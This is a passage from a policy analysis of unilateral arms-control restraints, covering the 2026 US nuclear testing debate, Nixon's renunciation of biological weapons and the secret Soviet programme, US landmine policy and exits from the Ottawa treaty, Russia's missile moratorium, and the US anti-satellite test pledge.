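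CNN's *Department of Energy officials to meet with White House* reported that the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), laboratory officials and Wright planned to talk the White House out of explosive tests. They couldn't formally veto a test, but the president can't test without the experts who would prepare the explosion. Meanwhile, for the first time, the United States voted against the annual United Nations resolution supporting the test ban treaty, and it was the only country to do so. Vladimir Putin asked officials for proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests, but his spokesman said the moratorium still stood.

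The February accusations clarified Trump's phrase. Yeaw said the United States would return to testing, but not to the giant explosions of the 1950s, and that Russia and China had set the standard. He gave no date. The Hoover Institution points out that this standard could allow very different yields. Matching Russia's alleged experiments might mean yields of up to about two kilograms of TNT, while matching the alleged Chinese test would mean at least ten tons, or five thousand times as much.

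At a Senate hearing later in 2026, Wright would not rule out an explosive test and said the decision belonged to the president. Senator Jack Reed said there that the laboratory directors and the head of the NNSA had certified for 25 straight years that the United States had no technical need to test. The Indian disarmament group CNDP's *US Senate warns of China’s nuclear capabilities hours before Xi Trump summit* carries a press account of both statements.

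On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to learn how to detect decoupled nuclear blasts like the one it believes China conducted (NNSA 2026). It recorded the explosion with seismometers, sound sensors and samplers for gas and radioactive tracers. The experiment should make secret nuclear tests easier to detect, which strengthens the moratorium, but from a distance such activity at a test site can look like preparation for a nuclear test.

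*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pushing for American and Chinese officials to visit each other's nuclear facilities. China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) says the United States was willing to discuss visits to test sites as well as laboratories, but that Trump and Xi did not discuss such visits when they met in September. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) describes the talks as informal and notes that Reuters could not confirm them.

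As of early December 2026, no country had announced an explosive nuclear test since Trump's instruction, and there was no public evidence of one. That lack of evidence is good reason to think there were no large explosions, but it can't rule out experiments with yields equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT. The last confirmed test was North Korea's in September 2017. In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, still spoke of an American test as a possibility. He said Russia intended to keep its moratorium but would respond if others tested, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026).

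### Whether the United States should resume

Schneider gives the fullest case for resuming tests. He argues that decades of secret Russian and Chinese tests have left the United States at a disadvantage, because even small explosions help designers check that warheads are safe and reliable. Tests of hundreds of tons could do much more. He cites a 1995 study by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, which found that a 500-ton limit would let designers study how a primary's booster gas ignites, a critical step towards the primary's full power. China could use such tests to develop small battlefield weapons, or lighter warheads so that one missile could carry several.

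This argument depends on the accusations being true, and it is much stronger for China than for Russia. The 1995 JASON study also concluded that the United States could be highly confident in its existing weapons without such tests. A 2012 National Research Council report, cited by the Hoover Institution, found that hydronuclear tests would be of limited value to the United States compared with the tools it already had. Even if rivals are cheating, running similar tests would not necessarily make up for what they have learned.

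Another argument for a test is that it could press Russia and China into arms control talks, and officials in Trump's first administration discussed a quick test for that purpose in 2020. China has kept refusing to negotiate limits on its arsenal, which is what Washington most wants, though supporters could point out that it suggested site visits after Trump threatened to test. After an actual test, Washington could no longer use the threat of one to bargain, and Russia and China would have a reason to test as well.

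Opponents of renewed testing worry most that it would help America's rivals more than America. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that the United States has the most test data and the best computers, so Russia and China could use new tests to catch up. India, Pakistan and North Korea might then test too. Hecker's argument explains why self-interest has been enough to preserve the American moratorium. The same reasoning does not apply to China, which has less to lose from a new round of testing.

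A test would probably also lose a president support at home. In May 2025 Nevada's legislature unanimously backed the moratorium, and in a 2024 University of Maryland survey 75 per cent of Americans supported the global halt to testing. However, the survey was taken before the US government accused China of a specific test.

Countries could restore equality without explosions by monitoring one another's experiments. In June 2023 the head of the NNSA offered to let other countries bring radiation detectors to American subcritical experiments if they allowed the same at theirs. Neutron counters could show whether a chain reaction had sustained itself, and therefore whether experiments at the known sites are subcritical, which distant seismometers cannot determine. Governments would then no longer have to argue about what another state's undefined moratorium permits. The detectors could not reveal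 what happened at Lop Nur in 2020 or prevent a test at an undeclared site.

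## The US renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which use living organisms to spread disease. He promised that the United States would not use them even in retaliation and ordered plans for disposing of its stockpile, whereas a testing moratorium leaves a country's arsenal intact. No treaty required him to do this. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but the Senate had never approved it.

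The American programme dated from the Second World War. By 1945 its main centre, Camp Detrick in Maryland, had about 250 buildings and 3,500 staff, according to The New York Review of Books. By 1969 the United States had stocks of agents that could kill people, make them temporarily ill or destroy crops. The Army had blown Q fever bacteria over volunteers in the Utah desert and dropped light bulbs filled with simulated agents in the New York subway, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001).

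The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), limited the programme to defensive research. It restricted chemical weapons much less. The United States would keep them for retaliation and promised only not to use them first. That promise excluded tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

The order did not mention toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. Toxins do not multiply in the body as germs do, so the president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wanted to classify them as chemical weapons. That would have allowed the United States to keep its 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. But the country could make toxins only by biological methods, so continued production would have needed the kind of factory that Nixon had just promised to give up. In *U.S. Policy on Toxins*, the arms control director,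 Gerard Smith, thought the military case unpersuasive and the political damage too great. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the option. In February 1970 Nixon rejected the reclassification and renounced toxin weapons too, whether made by bacteria or by chemists.

The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The stocks included 220 pounds of anthrax. The Defense Department planned to halve its biological research budget to about $10 million a year, and the National Cancer Institute took over laboratories at Detrick. But in 1975 Senate investigators found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a store of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. This broke Nixon's promise, but the store was far too small to amount to a military programme.

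### Why Nixon gave them up

According to the declassified record, the United States renounced biological weapons mainly because they were militarily useless. In October 1969, National Security Council staff summarised a review of the whole subject for senior officials, describing the weapons as hard to control and unpredictable. They also thought retaliation in kind would fail because detecting an attack, delivering a counterattack and infecting the enemy's population would take too long. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would have done the killing before biological weapons could take effect.

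The staff saw an advantage only in using incapacitating agents first, against a poor country that had no defences and could not retaliate. The stocks also decayed, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured confining the programme to defensive research. Nixon could overrule the Joint Chiefs because the decision was his alone.

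American planners may also have feared that poorer countries would adopt biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. If so, the United States had an interest in making the weapons disreputable, since it already had nuclear weapons and most of its enemies did not. This is plausible, but the October summary gives it little support. The staff noted that the agents were fairly cheap and that almost any industrial country could make them, but did not use this as an argument for renunciation.

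The timing was political. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes to grow. The year before, a nerve gas test in Utah had gone wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing protests abroad. *Biological warfare* argues that the sheep deaths poorly explain the decision to give up biological weapons, because a chemical weapon caused them. But the public and the government had long discussed the two together as "CBW", a term that Nixon's order began by abolishing. Giving up biological weapons, which the administration did not need, could therefore relieve pressure on the chemical weapons it wanted to keep.

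Nixon publicly warned that biological warfare might cause "global epidemics". This was a good argument against biological weapons in general but a weak one against the American arsenal, because none of its agents spread from person to person.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in August 1969. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons in the same treaty, but it dropped this demand in 1971 and negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents and toxins except for protective or other peaceful purposes.

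The American renunciation helped make this treaty possible. As the October summary pointed out, the United States could support the British draft only if it limited its own programme to defensive research. The renunciation also left the United States with nothing to trade for Soviet concessions. The convention has no inspectors, and a state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could probably accept such weak terms because it had already decided it did not need the weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did.

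### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since about 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that by the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that military commanders considered closing it. One cause of the low output was Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories had dominated Soviet biology for decades and kept a generation of scientists from learning genetics.

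Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov revived the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, wanted the country to catch up in molecular biology. Smirnov had long run the weapons programme and wanted to save it. Colleagues credited Ovchinnikov, perhaps apocryphally, with saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Sometime between 1969 and 1971 the leadership agreed to a much larger programme based on genetic engineering, and a top-secret order of 1971 called for a new organisation, Biopreparat, to work on it behind a civilian front. The Soviet Union was therefore already expanding its programme when it signed the convention and promised not to have one.

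At its height the programme used five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Its scientists altered bacteria and viruses to make them more infectious, deadlier or hardier. For example, they worked on plague that would resist common antibiotics. They also developed livestock and crop diseases.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons plant but couldn't prove it until Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Another senior scientist defected in 1992, the same year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had violated the convention and ordered it to stop. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials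 have gone back to describing the programme as purely defensive.

### Whether American restraint encouraged it

Many people in the Soviet programme heard that the American renunciation was a trick. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, claimed that the United States was still developing biological weapons and had moved the work to universities and private companies. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the Detrick buildings that were being turned into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

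American intelligence had helped create this suspicion. The Army and the FBI used a double agent in the late 1960s to mislead Moscow about an American germ test in the Pacific and to suggest that a vigorous programme was continuing, according to the blog post *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012). Leitenberg writes that such messages continued after Nixon's announcement. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the deception had been a little too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded in their history of the Soviet programme that the false belief "may have led to" a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

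The deception is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In August 1967, more than two years before Nixon acted, a secret Soviet decree called for preparations to match the American chemical and biological programmes. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officers must have known that the United States had disposed of its weapons, even if they told others the opposite. Wampler suggests that the revelations about the CIA's hidden stock also motivated the Soviet programme. Those revelations came out in 1975, too late to explain the decision to expand, but they could have helped justify continuing.

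Alternatively, Soviet leaders may have believed Nixon and seen a chance to get ahead. Leonid Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would carry on with massive military programmes while relations with the West improved. However, Zilinskas also thinks the American decision may have strengthened Soviet officials who considered germ weapons pointless compared with nuclear ones. Smirnov could answer them by insisting that the Americans were lying. If that is right, American restraint hindered the Soviet programme, and disbelief in that restraint helped Smirnov overcome the opposition.

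This seems the best reading of thin evidence. The Soviet documents on the decision are still secret, and the scientists who talked to Leitenberg and Zilinskas lacked the clearance to know why their leaders had made the decision. Later Russian statements don't help much either. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (Leitenberg, 2021) lists years of false claims that the United States kept an offensive programme, but Russia may or may not have believed the claims it used as propaganda.

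Destroying the stockpile was a weak signal, because the Americans were giving up weapons they thought nearly worthless. It also could not prove that they had no secret laboratory elsewhere.

### Where defensive research ends

Nixon's order left room for suspicion because it allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was necessary to work out what defences the country needed. A scientist testing a vaccine against a weapon may have to grow the enemy's strain, turn it into an aerosol and measure how well it infects animals, much as a weapons designer would.

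American officials asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research at a meeting in October 1969, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In July 1970, a member of Henry Kissinger's staff found that people in the government, including Kissinger, still did not clearly understand whether any defensive work needed to be secret.

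Whether the convention allows work on germs depends on the work's purpose, which can be hard to determine. Large quantities suggest a weapons programme, since testing a vaccine doesn't require tons of anthrax, but small experiments could be for either offence or defence. Soviet institutes often did both kinds of research side by side. The present head of Ovchinnikov's old institute still describes the Soviet programme as a response to the need for "biosecurity".

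In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret American projects. The Texas Observer's *Building the Bio-Bombs* names two of them, "Clear Vision" and "Bacchus". Under Clear Vision, the CIA had a model of a Soviet germ bomblet built and tested. Under Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The Pentagon also planned to make a genetically altered anthrax strain that might defeat existing vaccines.

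Defenders of these projects argued that the country could not prepare for weapons it did not understand, and that the bomblets and the factory contained no live weapon agents. Critics had a good legal objection to the bomblet, which some American officials shared. The convention's exception for protective purposes covers germs and toxins, but a separate clause bans equipment designed to deliver them in war. The projects at least stretched the 1969 promise, and Washington would almost certainly have objected if Iran had secretly tested a similar bomblet, whatever Iran called it.

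Inspections could have made such work easier to judge. In July 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added monitoring to the convention. The Bush administration doubted the protocol would catch cheating and feared it would expose defensive research and commercial secrets. As in the dispute over very small nuclear tests, the government wanted to keep some borderline activities and decide for itself that they were legal.

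### Why the United States did not rearm

The accident at Sverdlovsk gave American leaders a reason to reconsider the renunciation, and Pasechnik's disclosures gave them a much stronger one, but they did not resume making biological weapons. During the 1980s the Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of violating the convention and spent more on biological defence. By then the United States was bound by the convention, so rearming openly would have meant withdrawing from it and giving up the advantage of being the side that had kept its word.

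The military reasoning of 1969 also still applied. Germ weapons were still slow and unpredictable, and the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation. Vaccines, masks and detectors were a more useful response to the Soviet programme. By the time Yeltsin confirmed the violation, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Washington was more concerned with closing the old plants and keeping their scientists from selling their skills. Doubts about Russia have since returned. Its military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders, and in 2022 the State Department assessed that Russia had an offensive programme, but the United States has not revived its own.

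The American promise has lasted for more than half a century, even though the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. But the United States judged that it was giving up very little, so the promise's survival can't show how a government would behave if it thought the forbidden weapon might win or prevent a war. That judgement depended on having nuclear weapons and on the biology of the 1960s, and it was open to dispute. Secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a large scale, and Soviet planners saw uses for them in several kinds of war.

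Chemical weapons offer a better test than biological weapons because US officials saw a battlefield use for them. If the Soviet army attacked with nerve gas, a reply in kind would force Soviet soldiers to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing too. The United States also stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969, but it started again in December 1987, when it still faced the Soviet Union and officials believed the Soviets had the stronger chemical forces in Europe. The comparison is imperfect because no treaty yet banned making chemical weapons.

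## Limits on landmines, intermediate-range missiles and anti-satellite tests

Landmines, like nerve gas, are obviously useful in battle, so armies give them up less willingly than they gave up germ weapons. The United States has repeatedly limited its own use of mines and then lifted the limits. It has also promised to stop destroying satellites in missile tests, and Russia promised not to be the first to deploy intermediate-range missiles. The war in Ukraine and the rivalry with China have tested all these promises in the 2020s.

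### American landmine policy since 1992

In October 1992 Congress imposed a one-year ban on exports of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. No treaty required the ban. Senator Patrick Leahy, who led the effort, hoped that other exporting countries would do the same, and several did. Congress renewed the ban repeatedly, and the United States is not known to have sent such mines abroad for combat again until 2024.

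Presidents have set the limits on American forces' own use of landmines. They have disagreed mainly over mines that self-destruct after a set time, usually hours or days.

| Year | President | Where American forces could use self-destructing anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Anywhere |
| 2014 | Barack Obama | Only on the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Donald Trump | Anywhere |
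| 2022 | Joe Biden | Only on the Korean Peninsula |
| 2025 | Donald Trump | Anywhere |

The president's party predicts these decisions better than the level of threat does. When Trump cancelled Obama's landmine policy, the White House said the policy could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage" in a war. Biden restored the limits in June 2022, four months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had strengthened the case for mines. He had not acted quickly. Roque (2021) reported that the Pentagon was still applying Trump's policy in April 2021 while it studied the reasons for it.

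Biden's policy also ruled out transferring mines to other countries, except for purposes such as clearing them. He left the policy in place but made an exception for Ukraine's war with Russia. In November 2024 he agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and he approved a second batch twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. His defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, explained that Russia was now attacking with small groups of soldiers on foot, ahead of its armoured vehicles.

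Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limit on 2 December 2025, with immediate effect. In his memorandum, the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, cited "one of the most dangerous security environments in its history". Regional commanders can now approve the use of mines and tell Hegseth afterwards, and the services may destroy only stockpiled mines that are unsafe or don't work. Hegseth also ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days. The memorandum reuses much of the 2020 policy, including, almost word for word, its assurance that commanders can be trusted to decide when mines are necessary.

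Bush's promise that the United States would not use persistent mines after 2010 survived every reversal. These mines stay live until something sets them off or someone removes them. Hegseth kept the promise and requires all mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. The armed forces already had self-destructing mines that could do the same job, so presidents had little to gain by bringing persistent ones back.

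### Whether mines are worth having

Hegseth's military argument is that mines slow attackers, steer them towards places where American forces can concentrate their fire, and let a smaller force hold more ground. That is a reasonable account of their purpose, but the evidence that they have achieved it for the United States is poor. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that American forces had scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and that the Pentagon had no evidence that these had killed any Iraqis or restricted their movements. A wider 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, by a retired British brigadier, looked at 26 conflicts and found that anti-personnel mines had rarely made much difference to the result.

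The war in Ukraine has weakened the case against mines. In 2023 dense Russian minefields did much to stop the Ukrainian counteroffensive. The mines that stopped vehicles were anti-tank mines, which American policy and the international ban on anti-personnel mines both allow. But anti-personnel mines planted among them made it much more dangerous for soldiers to clear a path by hand. This matters most for a country defending a long, prepared front. The United States is seldom in that position except in Korea, where Obama and Biden both allowed anti-personnel mines.

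Amnesty International USA objected that Hegseth's decision would endanger civilians and weaken the worldwide prohibition. The Pentagon says its mines don't stay dangerous. In 2020 officials put the chance that a mine would still be active after its set time at 6 in a million, according to The Washington Times (2020). At that rate, about one of the 118,000 mines scattered in 1991 should have remained active. The General Accounting Office reported that a contractor had found nearly 2,000 unexploded ones in one sector of Kuwait. Some of these may have been harmless, because a mine that fails to destroy itself should still go dead when its battery runs down, but people clearing a field can't safely assume that. Even a mine with a perfect timer endangers civilians until the timer runs out.

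Hegseth also promised that the United States would remain a leader in clearing unexploded weapons. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, points out that the same administration had ordered American-funded mine-clearing groups to stop work earlier that year.

### Leaving the Ottawa treaty

Members of the Ottawa landmine treaty, which 122 countries signed in December 1997, made their promise to one another rather than unilaterally, and they must follow a legal procedure to leave. This makes the treaty a useful comparison with American landmine policy, which a president can change alone.

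Members of the Mine Ban Treaty agree "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, and must destroy their stocks within four years. To withdraw, a state must send its reasons to the other members and the United Nations, then wait six months. If it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. They argued that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown considerably and that their armies needed freedom to choose their weapons. Two weeks later Finland said it planned to leave too.

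| Country | Notified the United Nations | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The mine ban treaty's exit procedure delayed withdrawals only a little. The three Baltic states left 46 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the notice period accounts for six of those months. They had spent more than three years deciding whether to leave. Parliaments did not resist much either, and Finland's voted to leave by 157 to 18. American presidents, who faced no exit procedure, took between ten months and more than five years after taking office to reverse their predecessors' mine policies.

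Destroying the weapons caused a longer delay. Finland joined the treaty in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. According to Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026), it now plans to restart domestic production and make another million. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the expected date for full capability, almost two years after Finland became legally free to have mines. The United States never destroyed its whole stockpile, so Hegseth's commanders could plan to use mines immediately.

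The rule against leaving in wartime may even have encouraged an early departure, because a government that thinks it might need mines in a war has to withdraw before the war starts. Estonia wanted to be free to have mines, but its defence minister said in March 2025 that it had no plans to make or use them, which suggests that it was leaving in case it needed them later. Ukraine, which joined in 2005, had not left before it was at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine's foreign ministry complained that Russia, which never joined, had "an asymmetric advantage". The rule against leaving in wartime was written for this situation, but it did not make Ukraine keep its commitment.

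All five countries that left the treaty border Russia, but Norway also borders Russia and stayed. Norway hosted the negotiations that produced the text in 1997 and has long been one of the treaty's main supporters, so its decision to stay is some evidence that the norm against mines can outweigh a shared threat. The comparison is imperfect because Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, far from its cities, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long.

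*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From Dispensable to Necessary?"), a study by Sweden's defence research institute, FOI, concludes that Finland changed its mind about landmines mainly because Finns reassessed how Russia fights after watching the war in Ukraine. It also cites political changes in the United States and Finland, and Finland's population and economy. FOI's finding deserves more weight than a Finnish ministry's would, because Finland's decision is inconvenient for Sweden. Sweden remains in the treaty and interprets it strictly, so its soldiers in Finland can't plan or operate with mines that their hosts consider essential.

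Lithuania's first step was more modest. *Lithuania to lay antitank mines along its borders with Belarus, Russia* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reported plans in May 2025 to use mines to restrict an invading army's movement. Because these were anti-tank mines, Lithuania could have laid them without leaving the treaty.

Humanitarian groups fear that more countries will now follow. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. At least 84 per cent were civilians. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, Overton (2026) warns of civilian casualties and weaker humanitarian protections generally. Finland's leaders reply that the mines will stay in storage in peacetime. The countries that left can also point out that ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026)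 attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. But even a carefully mapped minefield can end up among people's homes when the front line moves. Mines and unexploded ordnance may contaminate almost a quarter of Ukraine.

### Russia's missile moratorium

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a cruise missile, the 9M729, with a banned range. Russia insisted that the missile's range was slightly under 500 kilometres.

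That year Vladimir Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned types in "any given region" until American ones arrived there. He invited the United States and its allies to do the same. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, explains that NATO rejected the offer almost immediately because it believed Russia was already breaking its promise. The United States had told its allies that four battalions of 9M729s were in place, and outside analysts think a fifth may have been added since. If NATO was right, a mutual freeze would have left only Russia with such missiles.

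In October 2020 Putin tried to answer this by offering inspections to show that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In return, he wanted to inspect American missile defence sites in Poland and Romania, which Russia suspected could also fire cruise missiles. Inspectors in Kaliningrad would have learned nothing about battalions elsewhere in Russia. Even so, in January 2022 Washington said it was willing to discuss limits on these missiles and how to verify them. It broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

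On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) reports that the missile has a range of perhaps 3,500 kilometres and can carry up to six nuclear warheads, but that this one carried 36 inert metal projectiles. According to Sputnik International's *Russia's New Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, Putin called the strike a test in combat conditions and a response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles against targets inside Russia. Russia could claim that it was keeping its promise, because firing one missile from a test range is not deployment in the usual sense. But Russia was now using the missile in a war, so the claim depended on a narrow definition of deployment.

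The moratorium ended on 4 August 2025, when the foreign ministry announced that Russia "no longer considers itself bound" by it. The ministry cited American missiles sent to the Philippines and Australia for exercises and, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025), American plans to station missiles in Germany from 2026. Three days earlier, Putin had said that the Oreshnik was already in serial production. He had prepared to leave the moratorium well in advance, as Nikita Khrushchev had before the nuclear tests of 1961.

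Putin had made his promise region by region, and the condition for ending it in Europe had not been met. The US Navy had taken a launcher capable of firing such missiles to a Danish island for an exercise in 2023, but the missiles for Germany were still only planned when Russia deployed its own. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, announced in December 2025 that the Oreshnik had arrived, and Lewis and his colleagues used satellite images to identify its likely base, a disused airfield near Krichev. In September 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that units of a Russian Oreshnik brigade were in Belarus, according to *Units of Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus* (Terajima, 2026).

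The American missiles never arrived in Germany, because the Trump administration effectively shelved the deployment in May 2026, as Höller (2026) reported in *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown*. If Russia had kept its promise for another nine months, it might have had the European restraint it said it wanted. This assumes that Washington would have made the same decision if Russia had kept its promise, which nobody can be sure of.

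### What the missiles add

Russia says that Western missiles directly threaten its security and that it needs its own in response. Judging by its record, the Oreshnik does not seem especially useful, at least without a nuclear warhead. Terajima describes the damage from its three known uses as minimal. *Oreshnik Misses* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) cites a leaked factory letter suggesting that faulty guidance may make the missile miss by tens of kilometres, though a Ukrainian newspaper has an interest in publicising such a flaw. Accuracy would matter less with nuclear warheads, but Russia already had other missiles that could destroy any city in Europe.

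Putting the missile in Belarus adds even less, because the airfield is five kilometres from the Russian border and the Oreshnik can reach practically the same targets from either side. The purpose was probably political. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov described the end of the moratorium as a way to "cool down overheated heads" in NATO capitals, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The Russian Foreign Ministry explains why Russia lifted the moratorium*.

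Germany has a clearer military reason for wanting such missiles. Its Taurus cruise missile flies about 500 kilometres, while the American Tomahawk flies three to five times as far. In July 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that Germany would buy Tomahawks and station them on its soil to close what he called a "critical strategic gap", according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Germany would not have its first Tomahawk until 2031, according to internal documents cited in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026).

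Critics of such deployments worry that each side, fearing a sudden attack on its launchers and command posts, will be tempted to fire first. Pentagon officials reportedly had a similar worry, that missiles in Germany would provoke Russia (ntv, *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?*, 2026). Supporters reply that Russia already has these missiles and that NATO would only be catching up. The danger also depends on the weapon. A Tomahawk flies at about 880 kilometres an hour and would need nearly two hours to cover the 1,600 kilometres from Berlin to Moscow, though it flies low and radar might not detect it for much of the way. The Oreshnik could cover a similar distance in minutes, and nobody watching it approach could tell whether it was carrying nuclear warheads. The critics' concern applies more to the hypersonic missile that the United States had also planned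 to send to Germany than to the Tomahawk.

### The anti-satellite pledge

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile fired from the ground, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Astronauts on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, sheltered in their capsules. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies straight from the Earth to its target without going into orbit first.

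Debris is dangerous because of its speed. Objects in low orbit often collide at around 10 kilometres a second. At that speed a one-kilogram fragment has an energy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times (10{,}000)^2 = 50 \text{ million joules,}$$

about as much as 12 kilograms of TNT. How long the danger lasts depends on height. Most fragments from the Russian test fell back into the atmosphere within a few years, but China destroyed a satellite at about 860 kilometres in 2007, and much of that debris is still in orbit.

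By the end of 2023, 36 other countries had made the same pledge, including every member of the European Union. None of them had ever carried out such a test. Russia, China and India, the only countries besides the United States that had, did not join. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the commitment. Russia and China voted against and India abstained.

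The United States gave up little by promising not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests. It had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, when a Navy ship used a modified missile defence interceptor to destroy a failing American one. It also depends on satellites more than any rival does, so it has the most to lose from debris. The promise still allows it to build anti-satellite missiles, fire them at an empty point in space, and use them in a war. It may also jam satellites, blind them with lasers, or develop weapons that attack from orbit.

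Some Republicans in Congress criticised Biden for pledging to end destructive tests without getting anything in return, while Russia and China were building weapons to attack American satellites. A destructive test has some military value because it proves that the whole system works against a real target, but a near miss provides most of the same data. Anti-satellite missiles are also becoming less useful, because armed forces increasingly rely on networks of hundreds or thousands of small satellites, which would be slow and expensive to shoot down one at a time. The critics were right that the pledge did not win over Russia and China, although it left both more isolated at the UN.

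The threat to American satellites has grown since. In February 2024 the United States disclosed that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which could disable large numbers of satellites at once. The United States kept its pledge, but another test that scattered debris in low orbit would not have protected its satellites from such a weapon.

Trump's missile defence plan, Golden Dome, is harder to reconcile with the pledge's purpose than with its wording. In January 2025 he ordered work on interceptors that would orbit the Earth and destroy enemy missiles soon after launch. Because these interceptors would already be in orbit, they would not be direct-ascent weapons, and tests would target missiles rather than satellites. Most of the debris would fall back quickly because the target would be moving too slowly to stay in orbit. The plan therefore gave his administration no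 reason to withdraw the pledge, and it had not publicly done so by the end of 2025.

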